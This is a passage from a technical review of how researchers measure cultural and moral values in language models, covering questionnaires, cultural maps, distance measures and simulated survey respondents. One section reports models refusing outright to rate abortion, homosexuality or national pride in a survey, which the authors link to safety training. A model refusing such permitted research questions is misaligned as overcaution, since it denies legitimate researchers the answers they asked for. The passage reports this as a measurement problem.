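Someone who would lie to the police to protect a brother and someone who would report the brother out of patriotism can have the same loyalty score. An alignment target built from the five foundations would treat them as agreeing about loyalty, even though they disagree most when loyalty to family conflicts with loyalty to country.

Zakharin and Bates also include a general factor, which covers a tendency to agree with all the items. Schwartz removes this tendency by centring, but Zakharin and Bates estimate it separately, so a researcher can see how large it is.

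Other psychologists propose different lists. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* mentions liberty, honour and ownership as possible further foundations. A rival theory, Morality-as-Cooperation, starts from seven ways people cooperate, such as helping family, returning favours and being brave. These proposals are hard to test against one another with existing data, because researchers could not find an ownership foundation in responses to the first moral foundations questionnaire if none of its questions concerned property.

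### Two meanings of fairness

Zakharin and Bates's analysis left fairness intact, but the word covers two ideas that often conflict. Suppose two colleagues earn a joint bonus of $1,000, and one did 70 percent of the work. Someone who thinks fairness means equality would give each of them $500, while someone who thinks it means proportionality, or reward according to contribution, would give $700 to the one who did more and $300 to the other. A single fairness score would show only that both people care a great deal about fairness, not how they would divide the bonus.

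Mohammad Atari and colleagues therefore measured the two ideas separately in a second questionnaire, published in 2023. It has 36 statements, six for each of six foundations, and respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* notes that the work drew on 25 populations and that the new questionnaire predicted a broad set of outside measures better than the old one. The review of personality tests adds that Atari and colleagues used it in 19 countries, in languages including Arabic, Japanese and Russian, and found better measurement properties there too.

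Reliability varies across the six scales. *The immorality of too much money*, which used the questionnaire in 20 nations, reports an alpha of 0.88 for equality and 0.68 for proportionality in Belgium, and 0.84 and 0.70 in Argentina. People's views on equality seem to be more consistent than their views on merit, or else the merit items are less alike. Proportionality is still measured about as reliably as the typical narrow value in Schwartz's questionnaire.

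The strongest reason for the split is that the two halves of fairness behave differently. Zakharin and Bates (2026), in *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations*, gave the new questionnaire to 835 Americans and 1,659 Britons. In both countries, older people cared more about proportionality and less about equality. If equality falls by 0.4 points between youth and old age and proportionality rises by 0.4, a fairness score that averages them stays the same. A researcher would conclude that the old and the young agree about fairness, when in fact they have moved in opposite directions. (The study compares people of different ages at one time, so it can't show whether individuals change as they grow older or whether generations differ.)

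Zakharin and Bates also group proportionality with the binding foundations of loyalty, authority and purity, while equality stays with care. The first questionnaire counted all of fairness as individualizing, so a person whose convictions have not changed can score differently on both the individualizing and binding axes in the second.

A model can have the same fairness score as a population and still give advice opposite to the population's view, because the score averages equality and proportionality. Suppose the population rates equality at 3 and proportionality at 5, while the model rates them at 5 and 3. Both average 4 on fairness, but if asked how to divide the bonus, the model would lean toward equal shares, and most of the population would object.

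### Estimating the morals of 48 countries

In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), Aliah Zewail and colleagues asked models to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer the second questionnaire, which measures the six foundations. Two of the researchers, Graham and Atari, had helped design the moral foundations questionnaires.

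According to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), Zewail and colleagues used data from 90,802 people, weighted to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. They put every question to several versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o ten times for each country, which produced 103,680 answers. They then averaged the answers for each foundation and measured the straight-line distance between the model's six scores and the population's. They also ran similar tests on Meta's and Google's models.

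The models tended to overestimate the moral concerns of people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and to underestimate those of people in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Their estimates were furthest off for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. They overestimated care and authority in Western nations and underestimated equality and purity in most countries.

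Splitting fairness into equality and proportionality helped to reveal this. If a model underestimates a country's concern for equality by 0.6 points but gets proportionality right, a single fairness score that averages equal numbers of equality and proportionality items would be only 0.3 points too low. If the model also overestimated proportionality by 0.6, the two errors would cancel and the combined score would look correct.

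The straight-line distance has a weakness of its own, because it mixes two kinds of error. For six foundations,

squared distance = 6 × (average error)² + squared distance between the centred profiles.

A model that rates a country 0.5 points too low on all six foundations is 1.22 units away from it, and so is a model that rates it 0.5 too high on three foundations and 0.5 too low on the other three. The first model captures the country's priorities exactly but underestimates how much its people care about morality in general. The second gets that overall level right but misrepresents the priorities. The distance alone doesn't show which mistake a model made, although the breakdown by foundation does.

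Centring would have removed the first kind of error. Much of what Zewail and colleagues report is about overall levels of moral concern, so a similar study with centred Schwartz scores might have found far less bias. Whether that would be a loss depends on why the human levels differ. If Nigerians really care more about these moral principles than models predict, centring hides a serious stereotype. But if people in some countries are simply readier to say that a statement describes them well, part of the gap comes from that habit, and centring rightly removes that part. Dolan doesn't mention a correction for such habits.

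Zewail and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. They surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and put the questions to the models in those languages. The models still underestimated non-Western moral concern. They found the same pattern with the seven dimensions of Morality-as-Cooperation, using data from 63 countries, so the result probably doesn't depend on one way of dividing up morality. The people in the main sample answered online and may be more educated and more connected to the rest of the world than their compatriots. The models are also old by now, so current ones may make larger or smaller errors.

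The study measures models' estimates of other people's values, which can differ from the values the models express in their own answers. But it bears directly on the practice of telling a model to answer as an average person from a given country. A model that underestimates how much Moroccans care about purity will presumably understate purity when told to answer as a Moroccan. UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes Zewail as concluding that social scientists should not replace human participants with language models.

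### Ten values inside a model

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked for Schwartz's values in models' internal states, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They gathered 26,334 questions that real users had asked chatbots and had a model answer them, both with and without an instruction to prioritize one of the ten basic values. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then judged whether each answer expressed the value. For each value, the researchers took the average internal state for answers that expressed it and subtracted the average for answers that didn't. The result is a direction for that value, which in one Qwen model is a list of 3,584 numbers.

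For each value, Han and colleagues combined the directions from the two conditions into one shared direction. They then applied PCA to the ten shared directions. The first two components explained 72.5 percent of the variance, and values from the same broad group tended to lie close together, as on Schwartz's circle.

This is far more than chance would produce. Ten unrelated directions of equal length would spread evenly over nine dimensions, so any two components would explain only about 22 percent of the variation. The match with the circle is looser. Han and colleagues rotated and scaled the ten points to fit Schwartz's arrangement as closely as possible. The fit accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the variation for the four broad groups. For the ten separate values, it was weaker but still better than random.

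The 72.5 percent figure describes how ten concepts are arranged relative to one another in one layer of one model. It doesn't measure how models differ from each other or from people, so it doesn't show that two numbers capture most of a model's values. Two models could both arrange values in a perfect circle even if one prized tradition and the other despised it, just as Schwartz's circle holds for people with very different priorities.

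Even for describing just the ten concepts, two components discard 27.5 percent of the variance, which amounts to about half the typical distance between values. Some of the closeness between neighbouring values might also come from the labelling. An answer that urges a user to help a stranger could be labelled as both benevolence and universalism. If many answers have both labels, the two directions will be similar regardless of how the model itself represents those values.

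Because the analysis starts from ten values, it also can't find distinctions within them. Tolerance and care for nature might have separate directions inside the model, but both would contribute to a single direction for universalism. Han and colleagues suggest that developers could use such directions to adapt a model to different values without retraining it. A developer who strengthened universalism to suit person A, the nature lover who is wary of outsiders, might well make the model more tolerant too.

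### Moral scores for points on the cultural map

If the axes of the cultural map captured what matters in people's values, a person's position on the map should predict much about their moral foundations. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli created 93,312 artificial people with scores for both. They defined ten cultural variables, such as religiosity, trust, national pride and attitudes to gender equality, each with a few possible levels, and made one persona for every combination of levels. An open-weight OpenAI model wrote a short biography for each persona.

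A language model then played each persona and responded to the ten survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and the 36 statements of the second moral foundations questionnaire. This gave each persona a position on the map and six moral scores. Greco and colleagues also computed moral scores without role-play. They had a language model rate how strongly each of the 32 levels goes with each foundation, then combined the ratings for the ten levels that make up each persona.

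Because no two personas have the same combination of values, the design can show how many different outlooks share a point. When Greco and colleagues divided the map into squares one unit wide, single squares often held hundreds of personas. In six of the squares, which averaged at least 577 personas each, many personas combined distrust of other people with a wish to teach children obedience and faith. One unit is a small distance on this map, where Sweden and the United States are more than two units apart.

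Two of the ten variables, gender equality and attitudes to outsiders, have no counterpart among the map's ten questions. Two personas can therefore disagree about whether women should have the same rights as men and still answer all ten questions identically, which gives them the same position on the map. The equality items in the moral questionnaire might well separate them, but if so, no formula based on the two map coordinates could recover the difference.

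Real populations are less varied than these personas. Using every combination of levels removes the correlations between values that make two axes a reasonable summary of countries. Some of the resulting personas describe very rare people, such as devout believers who find abortion always justifiable. Secular and self-expression values are even mildly negatively correlated across the personas, whereas rich countries tend to score high on both. The number of personas in a square is therefore a poor guide to how many real people with different values share a point.

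The moral scores need similar caution because a language model wrote the biographies and also answered the questions in character. Any link between map position and moral foundations in these data shows which values the model associates with each other. Models estimated purity and equality badly in Zewail and colleagues' study, so these associations may be least accurate for the populations about which models have the least information.

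## Experiments that place language models on the cultural map

Invented personas can show how many outlooks could share a point on the map, but not where real models land, which researchers have tested directly. A model's point can mislead when its answers are unreliable, because a slightly different prompt would have produced a different point. Even when the answers are reliable, the reduction to two axes may hide how they differ from a country's answers. More careful questioning makes the answers more reliable, but it can't recover the information lost in the reduction.

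### Five GPT models

Tao and colleagues tested five models that OpenAI released between May 2020 and May 2024, all of which newer models have since replaced. They asked each model the map's ten questions and told it to answer as an average human being, without naming a country. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to zero. At that setting a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so they varied the wording instead of repeating the question. They wrote ten versions of the instruction, using phrases such as "typical person" and "world citizen". GPT-3 received only one version because OpenAI withdrew it before the others were ready. For the other models, they averaged the map positions from the ten versions and measured the straight-line distance from that average to each of 107 countries.

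| Model | Nearest country | Farthest country | Average distance to all countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden, 0.24 | Jordan, 5.14 | 3.35 |
| GPT-4 | Australia, 0.86 | Jordan, 4.19 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands, 0.21 | Jordan, 4.34 | 2.71 |
| GPT-4o | Finland, 0.20 | Jordan, 4.10 | 2.42 |

GPT-3's average distance was 2.39. All five models were on the self-expression side of the map. They differed more on the traditional/secular axis, with no trend from older to newer models.

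Tao and colleagues saw no systematic effect of particular wordings, but they acknowledge that ten near-synonyms are not a comprehensive test. The ten versions also shared one neutral tone, so averaging them couldn't show the effect of changing the tone.

GPT-4o and Finland are at nearly the same point on the map, but their answers to individual questions probably differ. In later tests by Nguyen and Ahmad, GPT-4o rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10 every time. A country can average 10 only if every respondent gives that answer. If GPT-4o also answered 10 in the earlier study, it was more accepting than the Finnish public, and its other answers probably moved its point closer to Finland's.

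### How steady the answers are

In August 2026, Nguyen and Ahmad published a test of twelve models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and nine small open-weight models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. They built their map from 88 countries. All ten models that received a position were on the self-expression side, including the four Chinese ones, which supports Tao and colleagues' main finding.

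To see how precise these positions are, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model on each item:

ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture.

Each σ is a standard deviation. σ_seed is the spread of a model's answers when it receives the same prompt ten times, and σ_prompt is the spread across thirty prompts, which combine ten wordings with a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. The denominator, σ_culture, is the spread of the models' average answers to the item. On the importance of God, for example, Google's Gemma2-2B had a σ_seed of 1.62 and a σ_prompt of 1.52, and σ_culture was 1.90, so its ratio was (1.62 + 1.52)/1.90, or 1.65.

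A ratio above 1 means that the noise in a model's answer exceeds the typical difference between models. This happened in 49 of 117 model-item pairs (42 percent), and the ratio exceeded 2 in 14 pairs. Abortion was the noisiest item, with a median ratio of 1.38, and the autonomy index was the steadiest, with a median of 0. GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six of the ten items, and GPT-4o-mini did so on two. The small Chinese model Qwen2.5-3B never exceeded 1, yet its position on the secular axis was above the top of the chart, so a model can answer steadily and still be placed implausibly.

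The name σ_culture is misleading, because the quantity is the spread between models and includes no country's data. Dividing a model's noise by σ_culture tests whether an item can tell models apart, whereas a test of cultural resemblance would need to divide by the spread between countries. Suppose that all the models rate homosexuality near 8, with a spread of 0.5 between them, and that each model's noise is 1.0. The ratio is 2, so the item fails the test. But if national averages have a spread of 2.5, the noise is only 40 percent of that, and the item can still help show which countries a model resembles. Adding one model with unusual answers to the panel would also raise σ_culture and lower every model's ratio, without making any model's answers steadier.

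The ratio adds the two spreads, which gives an upper limit on the total noise. If the spreads are independent, the correct total is the square root of the sum of their squares, which lowers Gemma's ratio from 1.65 to 1.17. The ratio also describes a single answer, and averaging over ten wordings would divide independent noise by about 3.2.

Some of the noise may come from scoring. Nguyen and Ahmad report standard deviations across the thirty prompts of 1.04 for Claude and 1.14 for GPT-4o on the postmaterialist index, the second-noisiest item. The index usually runs from 1 to 3, and thirty values in that range can't have a standard deviation above 1.02, so these answers were probably not on the usual scale.

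The evidence on tone is harder to discount, because averaging doesn't remove a shift that many prompts share. The friendly prompts included phrases such as "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective", while the combative ones included demands for direct and decisive answers. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 map units and Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11. Mistral's largest shift was greater than the distance between Sweden and the United States on the published map, although distances on the two maps are only roughly comparable.

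Nguyen and Ahmad distinguish these measurement errors from the information lost in reducing the answers to two dimensions, and call the map "a lossy 2D projection of a 10-dimensional response space". They calculated their ratio item by item so that the projection couldn't hide unsteady answers. But they measured the tone shifts as distances on the map, so a tone that changed several answers in offsetting ways would seem to have little effect. They saw no strong evidence of this in their data but couldn't rule it out.

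In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compared the effects of question format with differences between countries. They gave five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions for which they had survey data from 15 countries. They varied the format without changing what the questions meant, by reversing the order of the answer options and by asking for either an option's number or its full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts often exceeded the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114, or about a third of a point on the original four-point scale. Two countries picked at random would typically differ by somewhat more, about 0.16. The comparison doesn't use a cultural map's axes, so the instability comes entirely from measurement.

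Khan and colleagues found instability in a hiring task too. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters to express opposite poles of Hofstede's six dimensions, such as individualism and collectivism, and the five models judged 600 pairs of letters. The models' preferences depended on the format of the evaluation. Khan and colleagues also revisited a study by Mazeika and colleagues, which had made models choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria. The study's main findings did not hold up once a model could say it was indifferent, which suggests that a forced choice can create the appearance of a preference.

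### Refusals and missing items

A model's position on the map is calculated from all ten answers, so a single refusal can leave it without a position. Meta's Llama3.1-8B refused to rate abortion and homosexuality under all thirty prompts. AceGPT-7B, a model further trained on Arabic text, refused to answer the question about national pride under all thirty prompts and some other questions under some prompts. Nguyen and Ahmad therefore left both models off the map. An evaluator who compared answers question by question could still have used Llama's other eight.

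Filling the gap with a neutral value would give a model that won't discuss national pride the same score as one whose answers express moderate pride, making its position on the map hard to interpret. As an illustration, Nguyen and Ahmad gave AceGPT the midpoint of the national pride scale. Its point landed near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern or North African country nearby, though they don't endorse this position.

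Refusals are also concentrated on sensitive topics, which often separate countries best. Nguyen and Ahmad attribute this to safety training and expect more models to become impossible to place on the map. For users, a model that refuses to discuss abortion differs from one that accepts it and from one that rejects it, but the map has no coordinate for refusal.

The human data have gaps too. Daryani and colleagues, who split the ten indicators into thirteen components, found that nine of their 40 countries lacked data for at least one. Iraq's position is based on eight components and omits the importance of God and attitudes to homosexuality. The researchers scored models on the same reduced set, which is fair, but a model could therefore badly misjudge how important God is to Iraqis without increasing its measured distance from Iraq.

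### Whether one dimension predicts another

Anyone who calls a model aligned with a culture after testing a few dimensions assumes that it would also match on the others. Khan and colleagues tested this assumption with the 24 questions that measure Hofstede's six dimensions, using data from 65 countries. When they extrapolated from a subset of the dimensions, the resulting clusters were close to random and depended heavily on which dimensions they included.

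Part of this result could come from unreliable answers. If models' true scores on two dimensions correlate at 0.8, but half of the variance in each measured score is noise, the observed correlation would be only 0.4. Hofstede's dimensions are also only partly correlated among human populations, so weak prediction from one to another isn't unique to models. But neither point justifies judging overall alignment from a few dimensions. If the dimensions are nearly independent, an evaluator has to measure each of them.

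Khan and colleagues also used the 180 opinion questions to test whether models could answer from particular cultural perspectives. Even with optimised prompts, the answers remained erratic and unlike those of people. This seems to conflict with Tao and colleagues' finding that naming a country in the prompt usually reduces map distance. The two studies used different models and questions, but both results could hold even for the same ones, because a prompt can improve the two weighted sums that determine map position while leaving many individual answers wrong.

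### Rankings that survive changes in the score

*GYROval* (September 2026) provides the best evidence that models' scores aren't mostly noise. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues wrote 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action, and gave them to twenty models. A model's score is the share of scenarios in which it chooses the secular or emancipative option. The two axes are closer to Welzel's later indices than to the original ten items, and the emancipative axis has the same four parts as Welzel's: autonomy, choice, equality and voice.

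The scenarios cover seven themes and put the model in four roles. On average, models chose the secular or emancipative option 57 percent of the time when acting as someone's agent and 80 percent when judging another person's behaviour. That share also ranged from 55 percent on scientific themes to 76 percent on family ones. Both gaps exceed 20 percentage points, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which scenarios produced it.

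The order of the models changed less. The table shows the average correlation between their rankings under different conditions, where 0 is expected from random rankings and 1 means perfect agreement.

| What changed | Models | Emancipative axis | Secular axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 20 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Theme | 20 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| English or Russian | 11 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Temperature | 11 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

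The figures for role and theme look low partly because each role and theme uses different scenarios. Didenko and colleagues estimate that even perfectly stable models would reach only 0.80 and 0.56 across roles on the two axes, and 0.69 and 0.44 across themes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, but some models in the middle of the ranking moved nine places or more. The Russian model T-lite went from nineteenth to fourth on the emancipative axis when its role changed.

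These results don't refute the findings about prompts, because Didenko and colleagues used a single prompt template. They also kept the two options in a fixed order. Among the 141 scenarios where an automatic check could identify the secular or emancipative option, that option came second in 129. A model that favoured second options would score high in every role, theme and language, and its rank would be very stable. A pilot study found no substantial effect of order, but its size and results are not reported.

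If the order of the options isn't responsible, the stable ranks show that some differences between models persist when the situation changes, but they don't show that models with similar ranks agree. Suppose model A always chooses the emancipative option in scenarios about autonomy and choice, and never in those about equality and voice. Model B does the reverse. Each part appears equally often in every role and theme, so both models score 50 percent in each. Their ranks are identical and perfectly stable, yet they disagree on all 112 scenarios on the axis. A separate ranking for each part would reveal the disagreement, but Didenko and colleagues haven't tested how well the ranking holds from one part to another.

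A ranking also can't show how close a model is to a country. Didenko and colleagues don't put their models on the country map, because a share of choices and a map coordinate have different units. A developer with a national target needs to know the level of a model's score, and that level changed the most in their experiment.

### Accurate positions, inaccurate histories

Also in September 2026, Daryani and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus to estimate what share of a country's adults would choose each answer. They repeated every question ten times and averaged the estimates, which reduces random error. But the estimates measure the models' knowledge of countries rather than the values the models themselves express.

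When the prompt named a country, the models' average distance from its most recent surveyed position ranged from 0.15 for Gemini to 0.24 for Qwen. That is roughly a quarter to a third of the distance that typically separates two countries, about 0.66. Without a country in the prompt, the distances were 0.49 to 0.62. The models placed Iran most accurately and Thailand least accurately, and four of the five least accurate positions were in East and Southeast Asia.

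Daryani and colleagues also report averages for the separate components, which show how errors can cancel. The table covers the traditional/secular axis. The last column gives the difference between the models' average and the survey average in standard deviations. A plus sign means the models' answers are more secular.

| Component | Survey average | Models' average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
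| Abortion is justifiable (1 to 10) | 3.23 | 4.14 | +0.32 |
| Children should learn religious faith | 41.0% | 31.2% | +0.20 |
| Importance of God (1 to 10) | 7.67 | 7.25 | +0.14 |
| Children should learn obedience | 37.9% | 31.3% | +0.14 |
| National pride (1 to 4, 4 = least proud) | 1.55 | 1.53 | −0.03 |
| Children should learn determination | 36.5% | 32.1% | −0.09 |
| More respect for authority (1 to 3, 3 = bad) | 1.55 | 1.48 | −0.10 |
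| Children should learn independence | 49.7% | 34.5% | −0.30 |

On the traditional-secular axis, the models differ from the surveys by 0.16 standard deviations on the typical component, but by only 0.03 on the score, which is the average of the components. The models overestimate acceptance of abortion and underestimate support for independence, and these two errors almost exactly cancel. The models also estimate that about a third of the population supports each of the four child-rearing qualities, although independence is clearly the most popular in the surveys. This barely affects the score, because two of the qualities count as secular and two as traditional. The errors cancel less on the other axis, where the typical component differs by 0.16 and the score by 0.09.

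These gaps only approximate the models' errors, because the survey averages give more weight to countries with more respondents. They also average over countries and models, so they don't show how much cancels for any one country. But ten repetitions leave little random noise in the models' averages, so unsteady answers probably don't explain the cancelling.

The models did much worse on change over time. Daryani and colleagues compared the models' estimates with surveys from about 1999 to 2023. When the prompt gave no year, the estimates for a country best matched a survey from several years before the latest one, by an average of 4.5 years for Gemini and 7.0 for Claude. Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt did not bring the estimates any closer. For ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models reproduced 45 to 68 percent of the distance the countries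 had moved, depending on the model.

The models usually got the general direction of change right, but most countries had moved toward secular and self-expression values, so a model's answers could do that without reflecting any country's history. To test for this, Daryani and colleagues shuffled the time periods of each model's movements. If the movements reflected when a country had changed, shuffling should make them match the surveys less closely. Only Gemini passed every version of this test.

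Six countries, including India, Japan and Zimbabwe, had reversed direction, so the four models had 24 chances in total to reproduce a reversal. The models reproduced a sharp turn at the right time in seven cases, and covered at least half the real distance in only four of those. Claude turned Zimbabwe around at the right survey but moved it only 19 percent of the real distance.

These failures mostly concern what the models know or can retrieve, but the choice of axes also affects the test. Vietnam also reversed direction on the map, but its path was almost straight when Daryani and colleagues traced it with Welzel's indices of secular and emancipative values, so they removed Vietnam from the list of reversals. A model that kept Vietnam moving in one direction would have been wrong according to the map but right according to the indices.

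## Experiments that compare models with people answer by answer

An evaluator who has a model's answers can compare them with a population's answers question by question, without turning them into a position on a map. Errors then don't cancel out the way they did in Daryani and colleagues' axis scores. The evaluator can also use the many survey questions that the ten-item map leaves out.

### Four measures of distance

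The simplest measure is the mean squared difference. The evaluator rescales every question to run from 0 to 1, subtracts the population's average answer from the model's, squares the difference, and averages the squares over the questions. If a public averages 6.4 on a scale from 1 to 10 and a model averages 8.2, the rescaled answers are 0.6 and 0.8, and the squared difference is 0.04. This measure uses only averages, so a divided public and a unanimous one with the same average produce the same score.

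Kullback–Leibler divergence compares how often people and a model give each answer. For every answer, the evaluator multiplies one share by the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares, then adds up the results. Suppose the public splits evenly on a yes-or-no question and a model says yes 90 percent of the time. The divergence is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51.

The divergence is 0.37 when calculated from the model's shares instead, so the direction matters. The divergence calculated from the public's shares is infinite if the model never gives an answer that some people give. Divergence also ignores the order of the answers. If everyone in a country answers 1 on a ten-point scale, a model that always answers 2 scores as badly as one that always answers 10.

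Wasserstein distance takes the order of the answer options into account. It is the smallest average distance that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If half a country answers 1, half answers 9, and a model always answers 5, every answer has to move four points, so the distance is 4. The mean squared difference for the same question is zero, because the country and the model have the same average answer.

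Muthukrishna and colleagues (2020) adapted the fixation index from genetics to measure the cultural distance between countries from World Values Survey answers. In its simplest form, the index is the share of the variance in an answer that lies between two populations. If 60 percent of one population and 40 percent of another say yes, the variance between them is 0.1² = 0.01, the total variance is 0.25, and the index is 0.01/0.25 = 0.04. *The “WEIRDEST” Organizations in the World?* gives the index's theoretical range as 0 to 1, but real distances are small because people within a country disagree so much. In *Social networks are shaped by culturally contingent assessments of social competence*, a study of students on an American MBA programme, the foreign students' home countries had distances of 0.025 to 0.192 from the United States.

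### Which views go together

An evaluator who applies any of the four measures one question at a time can miss how answers to different questions are related. Suppose half a population wants religion to play a larger role in society, and half thinks that mothers of young children should stay at home. The two halves may be the same people or entirely different people. In either case, a model can match both percentages exactly and still be wrong about whether someone who holds the first view is likely to hold the second.

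Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, proposed a measure for this called self-correlation distance. It takes three steps:

1. For every pair of questions, calculate the correlation between the answers across a country's respondents. With 143 questions, there are 10,153 pairs.
2. Run the questionnaire on the model many times and calculate the same correlations, treating each run as one respondent.
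3. Subtract one table of correlations from the other, square the differences, add them up and take the square root.

Suppose three questions give three pairs, with correlations of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 among people and 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 among a model's runs. If each pair is counted once, the distance between the two sets of correlations is √(0.16 + 0.04 + 0.01), or about 0.46.

Libovický used 143 World Values Survey questions, leaving out those on income, health and personal experience, and rewording others so that "your life" became "human life". Four small open-weight models (Llama 3, Mistral, EuroLLM and Qwen 2.5) answered in English, German and Czech. Each run was a single conversation covering the whole questionnaire, in which the model either gave only a number or reasoned first. Libovický compared the models' answers with those of people in the United States, Britain, Czechia, Germany, Iran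 and China.

The table shows distances from the American public when models answered in English and sampled each word according to its probability. "Strength" is the overall size of the correlations, which is 1.66 for Americans.

| Compared with Americans | Mean squared difference | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Strength | Self-correlation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, reasoning first | 0.022 | 0.26 | 2.80 | 1.62 |
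| Mistral, number only | 0.041 | 0.77 | 1.77 | 1.17 |
| Llama 3, reasoning first | 0.059 | 1.47 | 1.70 | 1.29 |
| Llama 3, number only | 0.073 | 2.99 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| EuroLLM, reasoning first | 0.125 | 0.97 | 2.97 | 1.74 |
| EuroLLM, number only | 0.059 | 0.72 | 2.55 | 1.56 |
| Qwen 2.5, reasoning first | 0.062 | 1.13 | 1.52 | 1.25 |
| Qwen 2.5, number only | 0.074 | 1.27 | 3.33 | 2.13 |
| British public | 0.009 | 0.07 or 0.15 | 1.54 | 0.79 |
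| Iranian public | 0.046 | 0.34 or 0.41 | 1.06 | 0.95 |

(The two figures for each public are the two directions of the divergence.)

When Mistral reasoned before answering, its average answers were close to those of Americans, with a mean squared difference of 0.022, within the range of 0.009 to 0.024 that separates the Western publics. But its answers to different questions were much more strongly correlated with each other, and its self-correlation distance was 1.62, compared with 0.64 to 0.95 between the six human populations. Libovický concludes that measures that treat answers as independent overestimate alignment.

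That conclusion holds for Mistral, but not every model shows the trade-off. Across all languages and countries, setups with a smaller mean squared difference tended to have a larger self-correlation distance for Mistral (a correlation of −0.66) and Llama (−0.37). For EuroLLM and Qwen the correlation was weakly positive, so setups that matched people's answers more closely also tended to match the pattern slightly better.

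Self-correlation distance also mixes the pattern of the correlations with their strength. In the example with three pairs, a model whose answers were completely unrelated to one another would be 0.46 from the public, the same distance as the model that had the right pattern at double strength. The same thing seems to happen in the real data. Germany and Iran are the furthest apart of the six countries on average answers, at 0.069, but their self-correlation distance of 0.66 is among the smallest, probably because correlations are weak in both. When Llama gave only numbers in English, its self-correlation distance from China was 0.93, within the range for human populations, although its Kullback–Leibler divergence from China was 3.23 and no two human populations exceeded 0.44.

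The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The distance between two tables of correlations can't be smaller than the difference in their strengths. Mistral reasoning in Czech has a strength of 3.32 and the Iranian public 1.06, a difference of 2.26, but the reported distance between them is 2.09. The strength and distance columns apparently use different scales or leave out different pairs, so small differences in them are best ignored.

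How a model chooses its words mattered as much as the choice of measure. When Mistral reasoned first but always took its most probable next word, its mean squared difference from Americans rose from 0.022 to 0.188, which is far larger than the difference between any two of the countries. This may be partly because averaging random answers pulls them toward the middle of the scale, where many national averages lie.

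### Runs of a model are not respondents

Self-correlation distance treats runs of a model as if they were different people. Libovický defends this with the idea that a language model contains many possible agents, and that each conversation may draw out one of them. But runs with the same prompt differ only because of random word choices, whereas differences between people come from their upbringing, beliefs and circumstances, and mostly persist. Each run was also a single conversation, so a chance answer early on could influence later ones and create correlations that come from the model staying consistent with itself.

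*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) tested a more realistic substitute. Models were given the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three American surveys and answered as those people. In the models' answers, opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as among the real respondents, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance. The most capable model, GPT-6.1-Sol, had the highest figures, but it answered all of a person's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent.

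The usual remedies are to make a model's word choices more random, tell it to hold mixed views, or give it a life story. Bang and colleagues found that these weakened the correlations mainly by making each simulated person less predictable. With the remedies, one Qwen model's answers were only 33 to 59 percent as repeatable as those of people asked again ten days later.

Randomness can therefore reduce self-correlation distance without making the simulated answers more realistic. If half the variance in each of a model's answers becomes noise, its correlations of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 fall to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, which match the human correlations exactly. But the simulated people now change their answers from one interview to the next. Evaluators need to check how stable the answers are before treating a short distance as a success.

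Bang and colleagues had more success when they gave each simulated person stable traits: a level of interest in politics, a set of value priorities and particular departures from the party line. On one survey, repeatability reached 95 percent of the human level, and the error in the correlations was 1.68, compared with a difference of 1.10 between two samples of real people. The other kinds of simulated people had errors of 2.24 to 2.54 when the researchers made them answer about as consistently.

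Another way to avoid using runs as respondents is to compare groups. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) put 193 World Values Survey questions to Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, for ten groups such as Germans, women and conservatives. The researchers either told the model which group to speak for or used versions that others had fine-tuned on Reddit posts by members of each group. Fine-tuning usually matched people's answers to single questions better, mostly as measured by Wasserstein distance. But it was worse at reproducing the human pattern of correlations between questions across the ten groups, scoring 0.09 compared with 0.16 for instructions, where 1 is a perfect match.

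Both methods did badly. Their ranking is less certain, because the fine-tuned versions came slightly closer to the size of the human correlations. Ten averages are also very few points for estimating a correlation, and these correlations describe groups rather than individuals.

### Matching opinions in four languages

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) asked a model to imagine surveying several random people about a topic and to write down the replies, rather than asking for the model's own views. GPT-3.5 then labelled each reply as for, against or neither. They used a rank correlation to compare the shares in favour across many topics with the shares among real people.

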